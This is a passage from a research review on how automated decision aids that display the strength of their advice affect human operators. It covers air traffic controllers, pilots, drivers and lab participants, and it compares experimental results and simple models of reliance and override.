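Participants' total workload did not fall significantly. The more sensitive settings slightly reduced mental demand but increased effort and frustration, and participants complained that the advice interfered with their plans. Some had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses, intending to turn one again a moment later. The system evaluated each command as if it were final, so it treated the first step of such a plan as a mistake.

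Professional controllers probably plan further ahead, which would make their intentions harder to guess. Advisories tailored to a controller's own way of working might cause less friction, but IJtsma and colleagues conclude that helping controllers combine information and leaving the decisions to them may be more fruitful.

### Marking the moment but not the move

A system can also draw attention to a decision without recommending anything. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, the computer showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that such a moment was important, and they had to find the move themselves. The players also played games without help.

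Revealing the move produced the best choice at that moment, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. They had not thought the move through, so they were less prepared for the position it led to. Marking the moment without revealing the move helped less at first, but it led players to think harder and improved their later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, the mark alone provided more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players gained less from it.

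Most experiments on strength indicators would miss such an effect because each mission or image is independent of the others. Air traffic control is more like chess, since a controller who accepts a heading change has to manage its consequences. The mark also resembles an advantage display without the recommendation, because it shows that the choice matters but not which option is better. It works only if there is time to think. INSEAD Knowledge gives mid-air collision warnings as a case where the system should name the action.

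### Narrowing the choice

A system can rule out the worst options, which is a middle course between naming one option and naming none. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile. An AI agent scores every burning tile, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The system then adds a small random amount to every score except the best, and offers the tiles whose scores are within a set margin of the best. It fades the other burning tiles, and the player cannot select them.

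This resembles an advantage display, but it also restricts the player's choices. The player must take a tile that is far ahead of the others, but can choose among several that are nearly level. A margin of zero lets the AI make almost every decision, while a margin of one leaves the player free to choose any tile. Straitouri and colleagues tested margins across the whole range and found that about 0.1 worked best. At that margin, players scored about 30% better than players without help and about 2% better than the AI alone, on a measure that counts tiles lost to fire.

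The small gain over the AI matters more than its size suggests, since people with decision aids often do worse than if they had simply copied the aid. Players did not have to judge when to trust the advice, because the system did not let them override it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would respect the same limits if they were only suggestions. If the AI wrongly rules out the best option, the player cannot choose it. In this game the AI could see the whole forest, but an air traffic controller may know about a pilot's difficulty that the system does not.

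Rescaling may also hide how much better one option is than another. In the earlier example, the three headings have values of 100, 90 and 20. If the system rescales them at each step, they become 1, 0.875 and 0, and a margin of 0.1 leaves only the best heading unless the random boost brings another within the margin. Values of 100, 99 and 92 rescale to the same numbers, so the operator would lose the choice even though the second option is only one point worse. A designer who wants to leave near ties to the operator would have to set the margin in minutes or miles.

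### How operators interpret silence

If a system gives advice only when its confidence is high, an operator who knows this can infer from silence that the advice would have been weak, but not which option the system would have recommended. Withholding that option may do very little harm, since the students in the vehicle task did about as well with weak advice as they had during practice with no advice. Operators with poorer judgement of their own would lose more.

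A designer cannot count on operators reading silence as "use your own judgement", because it can also mean that the system agrees with them, has found nothing wrong or has stopped working. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some pilots already had an airport in mind and felt confirmed in their choice when the system had not marked any problems there. That is risky, because an unmarked airport can still be full. By contrast, people supervising automated vehicles in Bogg and Birrell's study called for help more often when an expected alert did not appear.

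The experiments on selective advice mostly avoid this problem. Noti and Chen did not let participants change a prediction when no advice appeared, so silence could not mislead them about that case. In the Delft experiment, a controller might have taken silence as approval of the last command, but IJtsma and colleagues did not measure this. The chess result is mildly encouraging, since players who had seen a mark played better in the following moves, and evidently did not relax as soon as the mark was gone.

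A display could remove much of the ambiguity of silence by stating "no recommendation: the options are too close to call" or "no recommendation: the forecast is unreliable". The operator would then know that the system was working and why it had not chosen. Such a message also indicates the strength of the advice and gives a short reason. It differs from "somewhat confident: Plan A" mainly in not naming Plan A. None of these experiments compared the two messages. A direct comparison would show whether naming an option that is only 60% likely to be right helps operators or hinders them.

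## Why the experiments disagree

Pilots in the icing simulator and people watching graded alarms did better when they could see how strong each piece of advice was, but students choosing vehicles and people judging coloured dots did not. The studies differ in how accurate the weak advice was, what else people had to do and how easily they could check the advice, and no two studies differ in only one of these ways. Even so, some of these differences explain the results much better than others.

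### How bad the weak advice was

In the icing study by McGuirl and Sarter, the aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues point this out as a key difference from their own vehicle task, where the figures were 90% and 60%. Strong advice was about equally good in both studies, but weak advice was not. With two possible answers, someone who rejects a recommendation is right whenever the recommendation is wrong:

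| Policy for weak advice | Right choices in the icing study | Right choices in the vehicle task |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 25% | 60% |
| Always reject | 75% | 40% |

Some pilots rejected low-confidence advice every time. This simple habit worked well in the icing simulator but would have worked badly in the vehicle task. The icing display could improve pilots' choices without requiring them to weigh evidence skillfully, because low confidence meant they should do the opposite of what it advised.

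The other studies mostly fit this pattern. In the chemical plant study, red alerts were right 88% of the time and yellow ones 29%, so the best response differed between the two colours. In the coloured-dot and ship-steering studies, even the weakest advice was at least as likely to be right as wrong, so people with no opinion of their own had no reason to reject any of it, whatever its rating.

The icing result is therefore weaker support for strength indicators than it first appears. If a system has only two possible answers and the one it favours has a 25% chance of being right, it should recommend the other with 75% confidence, so a well-calibrated aid would never have produced the low-confidence advice the pilots received. With more options it could, but rejecting all such advice would no longer help. If there are five possible headings, the advised one is right 25% of the time and the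 other four are equally likely, an operator who rejects the advice and picks another heading at random is right about 19% of the time, compared with 25% for following it.

### Whether people can check the advice

In the chemical plant experiment, red and yellow alerts reduced errors only for people who could not open the raw data. Both conditions had the same levels and the same second task, so this comparison is better controlled than any between separate studies. It shows that the accuracy of the levels cannot fully explain why the experiments disagree.

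The value of a label thus depends on how much people can find out for themselves. The next table shows how many more right choices per 100 an operator would make by using the labels perfectly than by applying the single best criterion to all advice. The numbers are for a case where half of the advice is weak, which may not match the icing study exactly.

| Operator's accuracy without advice | Gain with levels of 90% and 60% | Gain with levels of 89% and 25% |
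|---|---|---|
| 50% (d′ of 0) | 0 | 25 |
| 69% (d′ of 1) | 3 | 14 |
| 81% (d′ of 1.76) | 2 | 7 |
| 93% (d′ of 3) | 1 | 2 |

On their own, the students in the vehicle task were right about 83% of the time, and the people judging dots about 84%. Both groups were close to the third row, where labels like those in the vehicle task add at most two right choices. The icing labels would have added about seven for someone equally accurate. The two explanations work together, so a label helps most when it separates good advice from bad and the operator has little other information to rely on.

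The time available for checking also matters. In the chemical plant, a new container arrived every eight seconds, so each check took time from the other job. The students in the vehicle experiment had 25 seconds per mission and used about 11, so they could study each one as closely as they liked. The pilots could do part of their checking after the decision, when they saw how the aircraft responded.

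### A second task

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another reason why graded alarms helped and their own labels did not. The people with the alarms had a second task competing for their attention. People with less time to check advice may depend more on a label that shows which advice needs checking.

Two earlier results support this idea. Sorkin and colleagues' likelihood display and the FAA researchers' training on the routing aid both helped only when people were busy. But a second task does not explain why people made fewer errors in the colour-only version of the chemical plant. They made fewer errors because they knew what the colours meant, and since they had nothing to check, spare time would not have improved their repair decisions.

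A second task seems to matter mainly when people can check the advice. The labels then save time, but the saving is visible only if people have something else to do. In the chemical plant, it appeared as more correct orders. In the vehicle task, the labels saved almost no time. Students with labels took 0.2 seconds less per correct decision than students without them, or about 20 seconds over 100 missions, and the difference could easily be chance. Had they worked the same way alongside a second task, they would have got very little more of it done.

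Participants might have stopped checking strong advice if they had other work waiting, since checking it had not improved their accuracy. The laboratory has already studied explanations using a version of the vehicle task that includes a second task, and Tatasciore and colleagues propose testing confidence labels with it.

### How often weak advice appears

Half of the recommendations in the vehicle task were weak, and so were three quarters of the alerts in the chemical plant. Neither experiment tested what people do when weak advice is rare, as it would be in a control room with a good system.

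For an operator with a d′ of 1.76 and levels of 90% and 60%, using the labels perfectly adds nearly two correct choices per 100 when half of the advice is weak. It adds less than one when a tenth or nine tenths of the advice is weak. The labels help most when the split is close to even, so the mix of advice cannot explain why they did not improve accuracy in the vehicle task.

On a single mission with a weak recommendation, the label helps more when weak recommendations are rare. It raises the chance of a right choice by about six percentage points when one recommendation in ten is weak, but by less than two when half are weak. Without the label, an operator used to good advice would follow the weak recommendation too readily. People may also notice an unusual label more. That would be a good reason to mark only the doubtful cases, but none of these experiments tested it.

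### Knowing what the labels mean

The vehicle students knew from their training how accurate each level was. Designers cannot always count on operators knowing this, and an operator who has to discover each level's accuracy may use the labels quite differently.

Gegoff and colleagues had already run a related experiment in 2023, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In it, 193 people chose vehicles with an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Each participant used the same aid for all 120 missions and was told its reliability only in words. One group was told that it was "only reasonably reliable", the other that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. Participants could then learn how reliable it was from feedback after each mission.

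People with the better aid trusted it more (3.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.3). Among people given the fullest explanations, those with the better aid also caught fewer of its mistakes, 65% against 76%. The gap in the vehicle task was almost the same, with people catching 64% of mistakes in strong advice and 74% in weak advice. So people seem to adjust about as much to a label that changes from mission to mission as to an aid whose quality stays the same. The switching probably doesn't explain why the students responded weakly to the labels.

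In the earlier experiment, participants with less detailed explanations rejected more correct advice from the poorer aid than from the better one, and the fullest explanations removed this difference. In the later experiment, which used confidence labels, a difference remained even with the fullest explanations, as students followed 89% of correct weak advice and 93% of correct strong advice. A doubtful label on the screen may be harder to set aside than a general remark made during training. The earlier experiment also gave people 60 seconds per mission, which may have let them use the explanations more fully. It counted a correct choice as a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate.

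In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning during the experiment.

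The researchers compared seven models of learning with a baseline in which people learn nothing. The best overall builds on a standard rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In the winning model, a person keeps two estimates, one slow and one fast. They report the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A difference that large is a sign that the aid may have changed.

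Typical values from one condition are an α of 0.03 for the slow estimate, an α of 0.35 for the fast one and a threshold of 31 percentage points. If both estimates start at 80%, one error lowers the slow one to 78% and the fast one to 52%, and the person reports 78%. A second error lowers them to 75% and 34%, so the person switches to the fast estimate and reports 34%. One correct answer then raises the fast estimate to 57%, and the person returns to the slow one, now 76%. Two bad recommendations in a row can cause a sharp but brief drop in confidence in an aid and leave the long-run opinion of it almost unchanged.

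Slow learning is a problem for anyone designing labels. With an α of 0.03, people need about 23 experiences to close half of the gap between their first guess and the truth. If they learned about each label separately, they would need about 23 examples of weak advice to get halfway, which could take months in a system that rarely gives it. This is an extrapolation, because Strickland and colleagues studied only a single overall reliability. They also found large differences between people. In one condition, the no-learning model best described nearly half of the people whose data clearly favoured one model.

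Even so, learning explains little of the disagreement between the studies. The vehicle students knew the percentages and received feedback on 100 recommendations under each label. The pilots flew only 28 approaches altogether, yet they were the ones who benefited. A warning that advice is usually wrong may take less learning than a distinction between good and fairly good advice.

Knowing what a label means may matter more for whether people respond to it at all. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students sort shapes into circles and ellipses with two aids, one right 82% of the time and the other 50%. Each aid had its own avatar, which worked much like a strength label. When the aids appeared in separate hour-long sessions, wrong suggestions from the better aid significantly lowered accuracy but those from the worse aid did not,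 so people relied more on the better aid. When the two aids alternated at random, wrong suggestions still did harm, but the researchers report no sign that the harm to accuracy depended on which aid they came from.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that reliability lost its effect once the aids were mixed, although people were still more accurate with the better aid on difficult shapes. The two may be compatible, because anyone who gave both aids the same weight would do better with the one that was right more often. The researchers suspect that people had trouble telling the aids apart. The vehicle students, who knew what their labels meant, had no such trouble.

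Feedback also does not guarantee that people will adjust their trust to match an aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the aid's reliability changed from block to block, and people's performance followed those changes but their trust did not.

### The form of the display

Experiments that varied only the form of the display give little support to the idea that people respond better to pictures, even though the successful displays used a graph or colours and the unsuccessful ones used words or numbers. In *Displaying Uncertainty*, Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) had people buy simulated stocks whose chance of a profit appeared as a phrase, a number, a blurred and coloured icon or a combination of these. The form made little difference to how well they did. In a further experiment, people gave the phrases, numbers and icons very similar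 meanings. Bartlett and McCarley later also found little difference with coloured dots.

People did do better when Bisantz and colleagues divided the probabilities into finer steps. To see how finer steps can help, suppose a "medium" icon covers equal numbers of stocks with a 40% and a 70% chance of profit, and gains and losses are the same size. The average chance is 55%, so the best policy is to buy them all, which is right 55% of the time. With separate icons, the buyer can take only the 70% stocks and be right 65% of the time. Finer steps help when they separate cases that require different actions, which is also why the icing labels were so useful.

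The driving studies tested a slightly different situation, in which the car drives itself and recommends nothing, but displays how uncertain it is so that the driver can be ready to take over. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had drivers work on other tasks in a simulator while a schematic face showed when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers with this symbol had more time left before a collision than drivers without it. They also trusted the system more, even though the symbol was a reminder that the system could fail.

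In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a row of seven bars. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) in *Automation Transparency*, drivers shown the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster when they had to.

Kunze and colleagues used an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened. Their 34 drivers searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway. Near the end, in thick fog, the car asked them to take control seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

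| Measure | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the takeover | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first reacted | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

Drivers with the heartbeat display did not react significantly sooner, but they steered significantly more smoothly and kept a significantly larger margin, probably because they already knew what was around them. When the fog came, they moved about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. Drivers without the display did not significantly change where they looked, although they could see the fog through the windscreen. The heartbeat worked by prompting drivers to look at the road, and gave them no information about the fog that they couldn't have seen for themselves.

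Drivers with the heartbeat display found fewer targets even in clear weather, spent about 12% of their time looking at the display and reported more effort. Helldin's drivers experienced the reverse. Kunze and colleagues attribute these problems to drivers having to keep watching the display. Every driver had either the full heartbeat or no display, so the experiment can't support their suggestion that several levels of uncertainty work better than two. It also can't separate the effect of the heartbeat from that of the red flash that accompanied each increase, which may have acted as an ordinary alarm.

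Later work on display form has often not measured what people do. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) ran two online studies, with 280 and 238 participants, who watched simulated or recorded drives. They measured trust, mental load and awareness of the situation, and found that colour conveyed an automated car's uncertainty best.

Air traffic controllers might choose differently. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *Attention Support with Soft Visual Cues in Control Room Environments*, showed six controllers several ways of marking a conflict they had overlooked. The controllers preferred changes of shape or size to changes of colour or opacity. Colours already have many meanings on their screens, so a new one is hard to recognise. Nylin and colleagues collected first impressions of a reminder and did not test whether it affected the controllers' decisions.

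The form of the display can clearly affect where operators look and how much effort they use, but there is little sign that it explains who made better choices. The icing graph may be an exception because it also showed how the aid's confidence had changed over time, which a single word or number cannot do.

### Separating the explanations

Expertise does not explain the disagreement any better than form does, since professional pilots benefited in the icing simulator but fighter pilots did not benefit from the probabilities in Endsley and Kiris's cockpit displays. The table compares the main experiments.

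| Study | Weak and strong advice correct | Second task | Means of checking | Effect of showing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter, icing | 25%, 89% | Flying the approach | The aircraft's response | Fewer stalls |
| Wiczorek and Manzey, colours only | 29%, 88% | Yes | None | Fewer errors |
| Wiczorek and Manzey, with raw data | 29%, 88% | Yes | Quick and conclusive | Same errors, more orders completed |
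| Bartlett and McCarley, dots | Varied, never below 50% | No | A look at the image | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, vehicles | 60%, 90% | No | A map, studied for about 11 seconds | Different choices, no clear change in accuracy |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, mixed aids | 50%, 82% | No | A look at the shape | Little sign that people used the avatars |
| Kunze and colleagues, driving | No advice | Yes | A look at the road | Safer takeover, fewer targets found |

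Among the studies in the table, people had a second task in every one where weak advice was usually wrong, and in none where it was right at least half of the time. The arithmetic suggests that the accuracy of the weak advice is the main reason the results disagree, but the experiments cannot rule out the second task as the explanation.

An experiment with eight groups could test why the results differ. The groups would do the vehicle task with or without labels, with weak advice that is right either 60% or 25% of the time, and with or without a second task. Everyone would learn beforehand how accurate strong and weak advice were. The map would stay hidden until the participant clicked on it, so researchers could count how often people checked each kind of advice. Gegoff and colleagues recommended a similar method in 2023 because they could not tell whether people had skipped the explanations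 or misunderstood them.

If the accuracy of weak advice explains the disagreement, labels should clearly improve choices in the 25% groups, whether or not people have a second task. Using the labels perfectly would add about seven right choices per 100, and even half that gain would probably be detectable in groups as large as those in the original vehicle experiment. If competition for attention explains it, labels should also help in the 60% groups when people have a second task, and people should open the map less often for strong advice, as measured by click counts. If labels help in neither case, the icing result probably depended on something the vehicle task lacks, such as the chance to try one response and then reverse it.

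## Whether weak advice leaves room for individual judgement

Designers also hope that weak advice will let operators decide for themselves. Leaving the decision to operators does the least harm when two options are nearly equal, but operators can't tell from a label such as "somewhat confident" whether the options are that close.

The experiments with icing, graded alarms, coloured dots and uncrewed vehicles showed participants how likely the system was to be right, but not how much better one option was than another. They also counted one answer as right and the other as wrong, so participants never faced a near tie that they could settle by preference. Testing whether weak advice leaves room for individual judgement, as the designers hope, requires a problem with several workable answers and participants who have some reason to prefer one of them.

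### A planner that rated airports

Choosing an airport in an emergency is such a problem. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground dispatchers, working under time pressure to find new airports for six aircraft at once. A NASA tool called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. The pilots could also use it to check any other runway within 200 nautical miles.

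Each pilot used three versions of the display. The basic version named the runway and gave facts such as its length and distance. Another added a risk rating, the chance of landing at the first attempt (for example, 55%). The fullest version also gave reasons for the rating. In every scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with a chance of at least 80%. For the other three, even the best option had a chance of between 40% and 65%. The table shows how often pilots looked into airports other than the recommended one.

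| | Basic display | With rating | With rating and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option was good | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Best option was poor | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots who saw a good rating often stopped looking, while those who saw a poor one searched about as much as pilots who saw no rating. But pilots who saw a poor rating checked the weather reports and airport charts behind the recommendation less often, for 41% to 44% of these aircraft compared with 65% on the basic display. A weak rating therefore left pilots free to look around, but it did not make them search more than they otherwise would have.

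Pilots chose the recommended runway for 79% to 95% of the aircraft with a good option and 73% to 86% of those with only poor ones. The difference was barely significant, and it seems to have arisen only when pilots could see the ratings. (One sentence in the results gives the opposite direction, but the percentages and the discussion agree.)

With the fullest display, seven of the 12 pilots always followed the planner when the option was good, and only two did when it was poor. The differences between pilots on poor options could be due to chance rather than individual judgement. Each pilot made six of these choices, and if all 12 had the same 73% chance of agreeing each time, about two would agree all six times.

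It is also doubtful whether these pilots were right to depart from the planner's advice, since every departure made a successful landing less likely by the planner's figures. A 55% chance of landing doesn't show how much better the recommended runway is than the next best, though it sounds like weak advice. Choosing a runway with a 20% chance instead would mean 35 fewer successful first attempts in 100, while choosing one with a 53% chance would mean only two fewer. Pilots automatically saw the chance of landing on the recommended runway but had to ask for the chance on the alternative. Sadler and colleagues suspect that the pilots believed the planner's risk ratings but doubted that it had found the best airport.

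In interviews, the pilots gave a good reason for sometimes choosing another airport. Many wanted to know whether it had services and facilities for their own airline, which was not among the main factors the planner considered. If the runner-up is only two points behind and the airline can repair the aircraft there, a pilot would do well to choose it. A display that listed the best three chances side by side would show when the difference is that small.

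### Several good answers to one conflict

Air traffic controllers often face problems with more than one good answer. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of two aircraft flying at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles. The controller can turn either aircraft behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both slightly. Many controllers like to turn one behind the other, because the pair then needs little further attention. Others turn both, which shares the extra distance more fairly.

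An algorithm that minimises distance does not account for the effort of watching the aircraft afterwards. The advantage it displays may therefore be wrong for a particular controller, since a route a mile longer can be better for someone with ten other aircraft to watch.

Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst tested how much such preferences matter with 16 experienced controllers. The controllers first solved a series of conflicts by hand. A few weeks later they worked the same traffic again, with the map rotated and the exit points renamed, and received advice that was presented as automated. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable solution. None of the controllers reported recognising their own solutions.

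| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The 18-point gap is better evidence of individual judgement than a spread of choices would be. Random mistakes would lower acceptance of both kinds of advice equally, whereas these controllers favoured their own way of working. But they saw no strength indicator, and nobody told them that the two solutions were about equally good. The experiment therefore shows that operators have preferences, but it did not test whether a weak label encourages them to act on those preferences.

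Workload mattered just as much. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Operators under pressure may take any workable solution, so a weak label could leave them the least room for judgement when designers most want them to use it.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. If people reject advice at that rate for reasons unrelated to style, then less than half of the controllers' rejections of colleagues' solutions (18 of 43 percentage points) came from a settled preference.

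Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the cause in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times. Seven usually turned the chosen aircraft behind the other one, four usually turned it in front, and three did each twice. This suggests 11 of the 14 had a regular style, but if all 14 had tossed a coin each time, about nine would still have made the same choice at least three times. The evidence of stable styles is stronger for the five experienced controllers, who all made the same choice at least three times.

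Westin later analysed the manual solutions from this and the earlier work together. Controllers were consistent about the broad plan, such as which aircraft passed behind, but not about details such as the exact heading. A replay could therefore match a controller's plan and still look slightly wrong, which would explain some of the rejections.

The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that controllers disagree mainly on near ties. Westin found no more agreement on the conflicts that favoured a certain type of solution than on the one designed to favour none, although one would expect more. If this holds generally, telling operators which cases are close would not be enough to limit their disagreement to those cases.

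A dislike of automation might also have led controllers to reject their own solutions. The follow-up tested this by telling the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a person and some from a machine. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, leaving too few rejections to compare the two sources. In a separate test, the trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance.

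### Adjusting advice

In simulations for the European project MAHALO, air traffic controllers could adjust a plan they mostly liked instead of rejecting it. They could accept a recommended turn, change it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The advice matched the controller's own style or the group's average style, or came from an algorithm that tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

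Controllers did not consistently prefer any of the three kinds of advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the algorithm's advice than with advice in their own style, and in one Swedish scenario it was the other way round. The advice in each controller's own style was rough because it relied on only six examples of how that controller had solved a conflict.

Westin and colleagues then looked at separation distance, meaning how far apart the two aircraft would pass. They divided the controllers by whether their usual distance was close to the algorithm's or further from it, and compared the two groups' responses in 12 cases, covering four scenarios with three versions of the display. The controllers with similar preferences accepted the advice significantly more readily in only one case. In that case, they typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed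 it by 2.6 nautical miles.

Across all seven measures, which included agreement, workload and response time, 11 of 84 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce about four, and one of the 11 went in the unexpected direction. Separation distance probably matters to controllers, but these results are modest evidence for it.

The nudges are more interesting for the design of strength indicators because they show controllers taking a plan from the system but setting the safety margin themselves. An experiment that offers only Plan A or Plan B cannot detect this. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, believe this freedom is worth having even when a controller makes the best solution slightly worse, though they don't quantify the benefit or the loss. Their guidelines recommend that systems look for the best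 solution where people can define one, and otherwise consider individual preferences.

A system could also apply the operator's preferences before it gives advice. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes how Guleria and colleagues scored possible solutions on travel time and on how well they matched a controller's habits, then recommended the one with the best weighted total. When two solutions take about the same time, the system recommends the one closer to the controller's habits. Controllers most liked advice in their own style, followed closely by advice that balanced style and travel time, and least liked the fastest solution.

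Individuals may differ in how much they care whether a solution matches their own. In an earlier comparison of two controllers, one accepted another person's solution only if it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes switched to a colleague's solution that seemed more efficient.

Westin warns that matching a controller's style can raise trust whether or not the system performs well, and the survey raises a similar concern about systems that become too persuasive. A familiar solution might feel like strong advice even when it is labelled weak.

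### The cost of going against advice

Operators may also follow advice they don't believe in. After the follow-up in Sweden, two of the experienced controllers agreed with the statement that they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model mathematically why people might do this. They assume that people feel worse about a mistake they made against advice. A doctor who ignores a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit, and a judge who releases a defendant against advice may face public anger. People may also measure gains and losses from the recommended option, and dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size.

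Suppose either kind of mistake costs 1, and a mistake made against advice costs an extra Δ. An operator who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible will then follow the advice whenever

q > 1 / (2 + Δ)

where q is again the operator's probability that the advice is right, after looking at the map. With no extra cost, the threshold is 50%. If Δ is 2, it drops to 25%. In the earlier example, an operator with 4 to 1 evidence against weak advice gave it a 27% chance of being right and should have overridden it. This operator would follow it.

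McLaughlin and Spiess consider both an extra cost that is the same for all advice and one that rises with the displayed probability, so that going against 60% advice feels less risky than going against 90% advice. The table shows the lowest probability of being right at which the operator follows the advice, with Δ set to 2.

| Extra cost of a mistake against advice | Weak advice (60%) | Strong advice (90%) |
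|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| The same for all advice | 25% | 25% |
| In proportion to the displayed probability | 45% | 30% |

(In the proportional version, a mistake also costs slightly more after following advice, because the system gave the other option some chance too.)

Whether weak advice leaves room for judgement, as designers hope, depends on which version is closer to the truth. If the cost is proportional, weak advice leaves operators almost as free as no advice. If the cost is the same for all advice, it does the most harm when the advice is weak. The operator from earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.76, would then follow 77% of weak advice instead of 62%, and lose nearly four right choices in 100. With strong advice, the rate would rise only from 95% to 98%, and the operator would lose less than one right choice in 100. McLaughlin and Spiess likewise find that the extra cost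 generally distorts uncertain decisions more than clear ones.

The model is theoretical, and the vehicle task provides some evidence against it. Students there leaned towards weak advice almost exactly as much as they should have, which is inconsistent with an extra penalty of this size. But those students had no supervisor to answer to. When an override goes wrong in a control room, a strength indicator could protect the operator if investigators accept "the system was only 60% sure" as a defence. It would offer little protection if they ask only whether the operator ignored the system.

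McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system could avoid the problem by returning "don't know" in doubtful cases, because operators would then have no recommendation to go against.

### Answers that replace "I don't know"

Five experiments with 3,132 people suggest that advice can change decisions even when nobody is likely to be blamed. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked online participants six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

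In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined in the last two experiments. In one, they had to ask for the AI's answer, and in the other it appeared automatically.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
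| AI shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| AI shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right 9% of the time and people without it 28%, averaged over the experiments that measured accuracy. People with AI were also far more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 in the one experiment that measured confidence. Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI less often, got more answers right when it was available, and declined to answer a little more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

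Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no label to warn them of this. Someone who assumes that an AI is usually right has good reason to answer instead of declining, and that assumption would be reasonable for most questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. This is more worrying, because it means the AI's answers replaced people's knowledge as well as filling gaps in it.

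The results are only indirect evidence about weak advice, because the AI's answers carried no strength indicator. A simple extension would be to add one, for example by labelling an answer as having a 30% chance of being right. A participant with no other knowledge would lose 4 cents on average by giving that answer, and ought to decline. If people answered anyway, that would be strong evidence that even weak advice is hard to disregard.

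Declining to answer also differs from using one's own judgement. A controller with two aircraft on converging paths cannot answer "I don't know". The closest equivalent is to put the advice aside and study the traffic, and the evidence on whether weak advice prompts this kind of checking is more encouraging. People in the chemical plant checked weak alerts far more often than strong ones, and the students choosing vehicles spent slightly longer on weak advice, though they became no better at spotting its errors.

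These findings are easier to reconcile given what other information people had. The plant workers had raw data and the students had a map, while most of the film viewers knew little about the turtle. Weak advice seems to leave room for judgement mainly when operators have evidence of their own. It leaves much less room for someone who would otherwise have to guess, since following the advice may still be their best choice.

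None of these experiments combined weak labels with known personal preferences, but the replay method that Westin used could. Controllers would again receive their own solutions and their colleagues', some with a note that another solution was nearly as good. If the note leaves room for preference, controllers should reject more of their colleagues' solutions when the note is shown, but no more of their own. If they reject more of both, the note has only made them trust the system less.

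### When differences between operators help

An operator who has information that the system lacks, such as a pilot who knows where the airline has mechanics, should be free to act on it. But other operators would probably make the same choice if they had the same information. Where possible, it's better to add that information to the system than to rely on whoever is on duty to have it.

Preferences about how to work are harder to share. If one controller finds it easy to monitor two aircraft that have each been turned slightly and another doesn't, each may be safest with a different solution.

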